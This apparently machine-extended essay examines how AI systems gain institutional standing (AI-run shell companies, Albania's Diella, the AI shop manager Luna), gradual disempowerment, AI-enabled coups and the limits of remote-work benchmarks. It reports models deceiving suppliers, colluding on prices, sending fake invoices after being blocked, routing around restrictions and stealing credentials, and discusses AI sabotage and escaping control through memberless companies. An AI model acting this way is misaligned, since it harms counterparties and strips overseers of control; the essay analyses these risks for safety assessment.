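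Many people confide in systems they know are AI. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 68% of the respondents, who were aged 15 to 22 and came from 16 countries, had asked AI for advice.

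About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most were not isolated. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but we cannot tell from a survey whether AI made them lonely or lonely people sought it out.

These figures are strong evidence that people are willing to interact with a machine, but weaker evidence that they would do what it asked. Gallup's figures only measure use, and asking a chatbot how to handle an argument with a friend is very different from sending money on its instructions.

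Users also choose to start talking to a companion, so it does not have to get past the first message, where most frauds fail. Its developer usually stores the conversations and can change the model at any time. An AI that took control of a popular companion service would therefore begin with some of the trust that Jia Tan spent more than a year earning, even if it lacked the skill to earn that trust itself.

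## Legal capacity, office and authority

However much a colleague trusts the AI bookkeeper, the bank will not release a payment unless the firm has given the bookkeeper's login permission to approve one. That permission is an example of *institutional standing*, or recognised power to act within an institution. Standing takes four forms:

- *Legal capacity* is the power to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name.
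- An *office* is a role that carries powers of its own, such as judge, company director or minister.
- *Delegated authority* is permission to use powers that belong to somebody else, as when a manager gives an assistant the company card.
- *De facto reliance* means that people routinely act on a system's output, whether or not any rule tells them to.

Two copies of the same model can have very different authority. For example, a hospital group might use one copy to buy its drugs, while a student keeps another on a laptop.

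| | Hospital's copy | Student's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal capacity | None, but it buys in the hospital's name | None |
| Office | None, but it does most of the purchasing director's work | None |
| Delegated authority | Can place orders of up to $50,000 | Can edit the student's calendar |
| De facto reliance | Wards stock whatever it orders | The student ignores half its advice |

Only the hospital group's copy of the model could leave several hospitals without insulin. If the group put a different model behind the same login, the new model could do the same from its first day. So a model's standing, like its accountability, comes from how people have deployed it.

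The hospital's copy could do all this damage without having legal capacity or holding an office. Public argument about the standing of AI has mostly been about those two things.

### Companies run by software

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could already get most of the benefits of legal capacity by running a company, since a company is a legal person that can own a building or sue a supplier. His method uses a limited liability company, an American type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. A founder sets up the company as its only member, transfers ownership of the software to it, and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the software decides. The founder then resigns, and the company continues to exist with no members and only the software directing it.

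In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the standpoint of Swiss law, Häusermann notes that Bayern made this claim only about certain American states. Company law often requires a business to be wound up after a few months without members, so the founder would need a state where the operating agreement can override that rule.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that companies with no human controllers would greatly increase the threat from AI. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. He also pointed out that a company's legal identity would let software hide what it is while it trades and accumulates wealth. A supplier who gets an order from a registered company rarely asks whether a person controls the company.

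This would help Karnofsky's AIs, whose weak point was the ally who held the lease on their headquarters. They would need the ally only to found Bayern's company. Once the ally had resigned, the company would hold the lease, and the ally would have no more right to enter the building than anyone else.

The company would still have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls each company that opens one. An AI could use cryptocurrency instead. It could also pay somebody to pose as the controller, but that person would be another helper who might tell someone.

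It also isn't clear that an AI would bother to remove the members. LoPucki wrote in a legal newspaper in 2018 that scholars agreed anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a corporation. A human owner who does whatever the software suggests gives it nearly the same powers, and looks much more normal to a bank.

Arbel and co-authors (2026) want to use this arrangement to make AI safer. People would own their proposed "A-corp" and AIs would run it, so a court could always find an owner. The company would own the computing power and other resources that the AIs need. Arbel and co-authors expect the AIs in control to share these resources only with AIs that have the same goals, until each company becomes a lasting party with consistent aims that responds to the threat of a lawsuit. That would make the AIs easier to deter, but it would also sort any AIs with harmful goals into well-funded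 groups whose members share those goals.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, starting with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the Idaho law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's law (*Legal personhood restricted*, Utah Code, 2026) forbids governmental entities to recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, astronomical objects or weather.

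*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

These laws would stop an AI from owning a server in its own name. They do much less to prevent Bayern's method, because the legal person there is the company. The text in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* adds that the ban does not revoke the status of any company that Idaho recognised before July 2022. A judge might decide to treat a company with no people in it as an AI, but neither law's wording requires that.

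An Ohio bill would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager and from controlling property, BeInCrypto reports. A Missouri bill would keep AI out of corporate roles and property ownership, according to Fox News. A company openly run by AI would break such a law, but one whose human director approves everything the software proposes would probably comply, at least formally.

The bans also have a drawback for safety, because they would rule out Salib and Goldstein's plan to give AIs property that a court could take away.

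### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella was joining his cabinet. He promised that public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Its avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress, said "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" in a video message to parliament.

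A minister's powers consist largely of voting in cabinet and signing orders. Diella has no signature and is not on the official list of ministers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person (a human being). The president, Bajram Begaj, instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. When journalists asked whether this arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, Newsday (2025) reported.

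Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of Begaj's decrees, arguing that he had created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, leaving the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) explains. But the ruling gave Diella no public powers, because the court held that the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace them, according to its statement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026).

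The full reasons followed on November 9. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella, the virtual minister, as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court also found that Diella is not a ministry, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility. The lawmakers lost partly because there was no minister whose appointment the court could review. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

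Diella therefore holds no office, and a human official has to sign whatever it recommends. Its practical influence also seems small so far. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it was making decisions. The following August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described evaluating tenders as something Rama says Diella will eventually help with. However, the court called Diella a tool for processing procurement data in its reasons, so it may have begun some of this work.

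If officials come to sign whatever Diella recommends, it could decide who wins government contracts without any change in its legal position. The people who control the software would then also have great power. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of taking kickbacks and rigging tenders for a criminal group. An official willing to rig a tender by hand could presumably adjust the software that scores it, and the result would look impartial.

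### Who does what at Andon Market

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market in San Francisco, has a less senior job than Diella but more authority in practice. Andon Labs gave it a company card, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna also deals with suppliers and customers.

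Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna refers problems such as broken tools or uncertainty about strategy to "the Board".

| Matter | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop | Signed the lease |
| Purchases | Chose and ordered goods | Approved the significant ones |
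| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

Moneywise is the source for the lease and the approval of purchases. It quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease. That is hard to reconcile with staff approving Luna's larger orders.

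Luna needed a lot of help with the dismissal in August 2026. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

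Luna has no legal authority of its own. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that under American agency law, which governs people acting on others' behalf, only a person can be an agent. The AI industry uses the word "agent" much more loosely. Legally, Luna is closer to a tool that Andon Labs uses to place orders, and those orders count as the company's own. When Luna bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, the supplier did not need to know who or what had chosen the quantity, because it could bill Andon Labs.

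Luna also shows that an AI's standing depends only loosely on its skill. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is far from the most capable model available, and its shop has not made a profit. It still has a shop, a card and staff, which many stronger models do not.

### Approval without checking

The formal limits on an AI's authority can be much tighter than the real ones. Suppose the hospital group requires a manager to approve every drug order, and the AI proposes 400 a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 20 hours. The manager will approve most orders unread, like the accountant who signs two hundred sets of AI-prepared books a day.

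An assessor could measure this by adding some deliberately wrong orders to the queue. If the manager catches two out of twenty, about 90% of the AI's wrong orders would get through. Counting how often the manager rejects an order would be less informative, because a low number might mean that the AI is nearly always right. Both methods test the hospital rather than the model. This kind of reliance matters enough that one of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns systems that people rely on heavily.

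Personhood laws do not affect reliance, and neither would the Albanian court's ruling. In both cases a person still has the legal power, even if they no longer use any judgment.

### Losing control gradually

Some researchers think that the main danger from AI lies in how much of society people hand over to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI being openly hostile, and without any single leap in what AI can do. The argument has four main premises:

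1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of those roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to make the replacement.
4. Once institutions no longer need people, votes, strikes and boycotts will lose their force, and people will not be able to recover their influence.

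Oil states offer some support for the claim that governments serve people because they need them. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less answerable to their citizens. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found any. This suggests that people could keep some control if they protect such institutions while they still have bargaining power.

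The prediction about competition seems stronger. A firm that refuses to delegate to AI may lose customers to one that does, even if the owners of both firms would prefer that neither delegated. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this process from capable AI to widespread use, then to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional and involving many AI systems, so a test of any one model might find nothing wrong. Much of the risk management would have to happen in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs.

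*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their power. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment might provoke a political revolt against AI or leave too few customers to pay for the next generation of chips. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires a decline slow enough that nobody stops it but steady enough that AI keeps improving.

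Skill still matters in their argument. Its premise that AI could replace people in most roles is close to the remote-worker definition, except that it also covers soldiers. But the definition does not distinguish a world where AI has taken 5% of those roles from one where it has taken 95%, as long as the models are equally good.

### Coups that need fewer people

People could also use AI to take power deliberately. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, considers how a small group, or even one person, might do it. It notes that even dictators rely on others today. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and those people can refuse.

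Davidson and colleagues then suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, and takes over much of this work. They identify three ways that it could make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect. A few people could get exclusive access to the most useful systems.

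Replacing officers with AI might make a plot more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers to obey, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so. The chance that they all obey is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 99% chance of obeying. The copies are likely to respond the same way, so the chance that they all obey could be close to 99%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and officers influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller.

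The same correlation between copies could prevent a coup. If the model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse at once, whereas 1,000 officers could not be expected to do so. The outcome would then depend heavily on who trained the model and who could retrain it.

The plotter's position is essential to this threat model. The report describes leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and all of them already control institutions. A student using the same model could get a very good plan for a coup but would not have an army to carry it out.

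However, Davidson and colleagues also assume extraordinary skill. AI with only ordinary office skills would not replace many soldiers, and replacing soldiers also takes machines that can fight. A president would have to introduce those machines while human officers could still object. The danger is greatest if the officers see each step as routine modernisation.

### Limiting what an AI can reach

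Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, arguing that humans became powerful through their tools rather than raw intelligence. They conclude that if power is what makes AI dangerous, people can restrict AI systems' power without having to stop them from becoming more capable.

Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend already exist in computer security and engineering. Under the principle of *least privilege*, for example, each program gets only the access its task requires. The AI bookkeeper could read every invoice but pay only suppliers on an approved list. A *circuit breaker* would cut it off automatically if it tried to pay out more than a set amount in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor also list audits, monitoring and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. They prefer these measures to preventing the spread of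 powerful models, because they think prevention would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

A capable AI may find a way around the restrictions placed on it. OpenAI's agents did so when they stole credentials during the attack on Hugging Face. Access controls still make such an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the AI's skill, so an AI's power depends partly on its capability.

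The restrictions also cost money, so the owner of an AI often has a reason to relax them. The main reply to the claim that standing matters more than skill is that capable systems tend to get standing, because delegating to them is profitable.

Let *c* be the cost of having a person check a decision, *p* the chance that the AI gets it wrong, and *L* the firm's loss from a mistake. If the checker would catch every mistake, the firm saves money by skipping the check whenever

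$$pL < c.$$

Suppose a check costs $5 and the AI makes a mistake in one payment out of 1,000. The firm should then stop checking payments below $5,000. If a better model makes one mistake in 10,000, the limit rises to $50,000. The most the firm can lose on an unchecked payment has then grown tenfold, even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

The calculation is also easy to get wrong. The firm has to estimate *p* from the AI's record, and an AI that was waiting for a payment large enough to steal would have an excellent record, as Jia Tan did. And *L* includes only what the firm itself would lose. If an AI with access to a power grid blacked out a city, the company running the grid might have to pay for only a small part of the damage.

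Only limited evidence suggests that organisations will behave this way. Andon Labs first had an AI run a vending business, which lost money, and has since had AI run entire shops and cafés. There, according to Fortune, a lead agent directs others that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. Petersson expects AI to run whole companies in future, but his company exists to find out how AI agents fail, so it has a reason to delegate that ordinary shops lack. An AI can also get a title for political reasons, with hardly any demonstrated skill, as Diella did.

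Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to limit the speed of adoption. That is plausible for hospitals and power stations, where regulators already control who may do what, but less plausible for approving invoices, which most firms can automate without asking for permission.

If delegation does prove worthwhile, a high capability score is some evidence about the standing an AI will have in a few years, even if it has none today. That standing may be difficult to take back by then. In June 2026 two visitors to Andon Market, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy some mugs while Luna was offline. A human employee was there with the mugs, but nobody had authorised the employee to take payment, and the sale took about two weeks of emails. A hospital that switched off its purchasing AI in an emergency could have the same trouble unless its staff still had the authority to order drugs and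 remembered how.

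## Which work the remote-labour benchmarks exclude

A hospital that lets an AI order its drugs probably does so because somebody believes the AI is good at the job, and benchmark scores are part of the evidence. The two main benchmarks of remote work, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, exclude a lot of work that people do from home every day in order to make testing practical.

### How the two benchmarks work

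The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The researchers bought most of the samples from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The final set has 240 projects, each consisting of a client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project is to animate a pair of earbuds, and another is to redesign a bathroom from a floor plan and photographs. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean was 28.9 hours, about the same as for a random sample of Upwork jobs.

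The AI receives the brief and files and hands in its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, usually spending less than 20 minutes each. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best rate has risen from 2.5% at launch to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

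OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), released in September 2025, bases its tasks on the American economy instead of a marketplace. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks for the 44 occupations selected. A task might be to prepare a price quote or a legal brief, and the average one takes an expert about seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without knowing which is which. By February 2026 the best model was winning or tying 74% of the time, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

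The 60% rule admits nurses, pharmacists and police supervisors, but GDPval includes only the part of their work that produces a file. A nurse's task might be to write a care plan. An AI could win every nursing task without showing that it can talk to a patient or calm a frightened one.

### What the designers left out

Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that involved physical labour, open-ended roles, teamwork, contact with clients, or work on a client's live services, such as testing its website. They also removed those that take time to evaluate, such as getting a website to appear higher in search results.

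These and a few other rules eliminated 18 categories entirely, including recruiting, project management, coaching, customer service, public relations and public law. Of these, only photography and performing arts plausibly require physical work, and the other 16 are remote work in the ordinary sense.

The final set covers only 23 categories because others dropped out while the researchers were collecting and cleaning the projects. Bookkeeping, information security and chemical engineering are all missing, though none was excluded at the start. An AI bookkeeper could therefore get a perfect score without being tested on bookkeeping.

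The researchers excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the test harder, so in that respect the automation rate understates how much remote work AI can do.

The AI also can't ask the client anything. The standard prompt includes "Do not ask any questions", and each brief is supposed to contain everything the AI needs. The researchers had already done some of the asking, because they sometimes went back to the freelancers for missing files or clarifications.

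Patwardhan and colleagues made similar exclusions in GDPval, leaving out manual work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people struggle to write down), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The tasks are also *one-shot*: the AI gets complete instructions once and submits its work without feedback. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who might talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, whereas a GDPval task starts after that decision has been made.

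OpenAI tested a small part of this problem by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5, which still could not ask anyone for the missing context, did worse and struggled to work it out.

The table matches each exclusion to the omission it most resembles.

| Excluded work | Benchmark | Possible from home? | Closest omission |
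|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Both | No | Physical action |
| Talking to clients or colleagues | Both | Yes | Trust-building |
| Asking questions and responding to feedback | Both | Yes | Trust-building; accountability |
| Open-ended roles | Remote Labor Index | Yes | Accountability; trust-building |
| Work whose results take time to appear | Remote Labor Index | Yes | Accountability |
| Work on a client's live services | Remote Labor Index | Yes | Standing, as privileged access |
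| Proprietary software | GDPval | Usually | Standing, as a licence and login |
| Personal data | GDPval; most law in the Remote Labor Index | Usually | Standing; accountability |
| Extensive tacit knowledge | GDPval | Often | Physical action, if it is a manual skill |
| Files that a web viewer can't display | Remote Labor Index | Yes | None |
| Writing that AI already does well | Remote Labor Index | Yes | None |

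Only physical labour clearly falls outside the remote-worker definition. The benchmarks are therefore much narrower than the definition, and a high score does not show that an AI meets it. The Remote Labor Index, for example, covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If all 64 count equally and an AI can do 41.3% of the work in those 23, it could do between 15% and 79% of the work on Upwork, depending on how it performs in the other 41. Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, so even the full list leaves out most permanent jobs.

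Adding the excluded work back to the benchmarks would not test everything in the last column. If the designers gave an AI access to a client's live website, they could see whether it used that access carefully, but not whether a real client would grant it.

The scoring also leaves out accountability. OpenAI asked experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, and they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Examples include a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation to commit fraud. Each of these failures counts as one loss, the same as a badly formatted slide, although an employer who had to answer for the fraud would give it more weight.

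Other benchmarks have much the same gaps. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used language models to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and work activities in O*NET. They found that the tasks were mostly about programming and that very few involved interacting with other people. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the tasks involved it. They attribute the imbalance to researchers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check.

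### Why they left it out

The designers had good reasons to exclude work that involves human clients or live services. A benchmark has to give every model the same test, and human clients would make this difficult. One client might answer a question in detail while another forgot to reply, so the models' scores would depend partly on which clients they got. Work on a live service also changes it, so a second model might find a website in a different state from the first.

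Mazeika and colleagues also left out most legal work because it is hard to anonymise. They protected privacy by blurring clients' faces and replacing company names, which is easy in an advertisement but harder in an immigration case.

The designers also had to keep costs down. In GDPval, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks. That made 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour on average, although experts could save some time by ranking several pieces of work together. Paying people to act as clients throughout each project would add thousands more hours.

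AI judges would be cheaper than human evaluators, but they can be badly wrong. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety tried one on the Remote Labor Index, after calibrating it on older models. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

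The designers also acknowledge the gaps. Mazeika and colleagues say that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Brand and Burnham likewise conclude that high scores would suggest AI doing isolated tasks while people plan, delegate and check. Problems arise when other people treat the score as a measure of all remote work.

Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without merely having learned the test, would have general skills that carry over to new jobs. By extension, an AI that can design a building from a brief can probably also answer a client's email about it. This is plausible for one email, which language models already handle well. It is less convincing for managing a client over six months, because none of the benchmark's 240 projects requires anything similar.

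Later versions have not closed this gap. The Center for AI Safety's July update added a second AI that criticises the work as a demanding client would, so that the first can revise it. This provides some feedback, but the critic works only from the brief, whereas a real client can change their mind or reveal that they wanted something else. OpenAI promised more interactive versions of GDPval, but the version Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR covers the same number of occupations, and its tasks still end in deliverables.

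Newer benchmarks often make the work longer or messier without adding people. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI systems on long professional tasks in healthcare and finance, such as producing appeal letters, credit memos and audit papers from mixed records. It covers the paperwork of an audit but doesn't test the auditor's accountability.

In APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, the AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files and unrelated projects. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Clutter like this may once have kept AI from doing office work, but it isn't much of an obstacle now.

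### Simulated customers and companies

Some researchers simulate the people whom other benchmarks leave out. *TheAgentCompany*, a 2024 benchmark, places an agent in a simulated software company where language models play its colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that its 175 tasks involve 56.1% of the work skills on their list, close to GDPval's 58.5%, but they count a skill as covered even if it appears in only one task.

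In the τ-bench family of tests, an agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, while following a company's policies. In the banking version, it also has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and it has obtained the required confirmations. The tests therefore cover conversation, which GDPval leaves out, but hardly any trust-building, since an agent could irritate every customer and still pass.

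Simulations of a whole business last much longer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each step was simple, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. Epoch AI notes that this version adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent.

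Models have become fairly good at running a simulated vending machine business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 from a starting balance of $500. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The last three models all deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. They did not collude with each other. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three other models began coordinating prices by email in an earlier competition. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

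A risk assessor learns more from this behaviour than from the bank balances. A real shopkeeper who kept unpaid goods might lose the supplier or end up in court. The simulation ends after a year, and a lie that no supplier notices raises the score. The benchmark tests whether a model can stay organised for a year, but it also partly rewards the conduct that persistent accountability is meant to discourage.

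The models may also behave differently because they can tell the customers aren't real. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), shows Claude Fable 5 considering whether it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This could make a model look less honest than it would be with real people, or equally, more honest if it detects that somebody is checking its honesty.

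### Businesses with real money

Two companies have avoided the problem by testing AI on real customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began billing strangers through the payment company Stripe for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the models' fake invoices, which totalled $12,431. Most of the models paused their own activity for the majority of the time.

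Qwen lost access to email when the providers blocked it, then used another tool that nobody had thought to restrict. GDPval would not have revealed this, because its tasks don't involve sending anything to anyone. But the strangers who received the invoices had not agreed to take part in an experiment, which is a good reason for benchmark designers to avoid using real people.

Andon Labs set stricter rules for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, but the models could not contact strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money. One that sold printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

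Andon Labs supplied most of the standing the models needed, but they lacked customers. The company had done the same for a café in Stockholm, where PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that it signed the lease. Fable 5.2 holds the record on the Remote Labor Index, yet its businesses failed, which is some evidence that producing good work for a client and finding a client are different skills.

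It is weak evidence, however. Few human founders would make a profit within 77 hours either, especially without approaching anyone, and Andon Labs did not run a human group for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, but it spent little on advertising, refused to accept some websites' terms of service, and sold nothing. Profit over three days therefore doesn't distinguish a careful manager from one who did very little.

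## The remote-only researcher as a safety threshold at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic attached safety obligations to a version of the remote-worker definition. It promised extra safeguards for any model that could do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at the company. A high score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index creates no obligations for anyone.

### What crossing the threshold required

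The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The October 2024 version reduced this to a checkpoint that prompted more testing and added a threshold for automating AI research.

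In March 2025 Anthropic split its new AI R&D threshold into two levels. The lower one, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company without human help. The higher one, AI R&D-5, is the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

The policy quantifies "dramatically". It estimates that between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a further factor of three. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such progress in one year, which is 35<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 1,000-fold.

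Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves not backed by a state. The company also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required a similar case and, at a minimum, security that could stop thieves working for a state.

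Anthropic worried about AI that could do a junior researcher's work partly because AI doing AI research could speed up progress until nobody could assess the risks in time, and partly because skill at AI research might be an early sign of skill at other kinds of research. The policy's list of changes also says that the threats at AI R&D-4 generally involve "autonomous internal sabotage". For example, an AI working inside the company might tamper with the training of its successor.

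That kind of sabotage requires both skill and access, but the threshold measured only skill. A weaker model that already wrote much of the company's code might have been able to tamper with its successor without coming near the threshold.

Version 2.2 also omits persuasion. In a footnote, Anthropic recognises that highly persuasive models may be dangerous, but says it does not consider persuasion "sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. The footnote doesn't mention trust-building. A threshold that nobody knew how to test might not have achieved much, but without one, a model that was exceptionally good at manipulating people and only modestly good at research could have stayed below every threshold in the policy.

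### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It had built a set of automated tests for this purpose, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, meaning that it scored too well for those tests to show that it couldn't do the job.

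In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. The model achieved 190-fold with the company's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. In another test, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, compared with fourfold for the expert solution. It failed some tests, including one in which the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%.

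On a separate set of small research projects, the model scored 0.61. A score below 0.6 would have made Anthropic confident that the model had not reached the threshold.

Passing the tests did not show that the model could do the job, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

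Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. The company said that all five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

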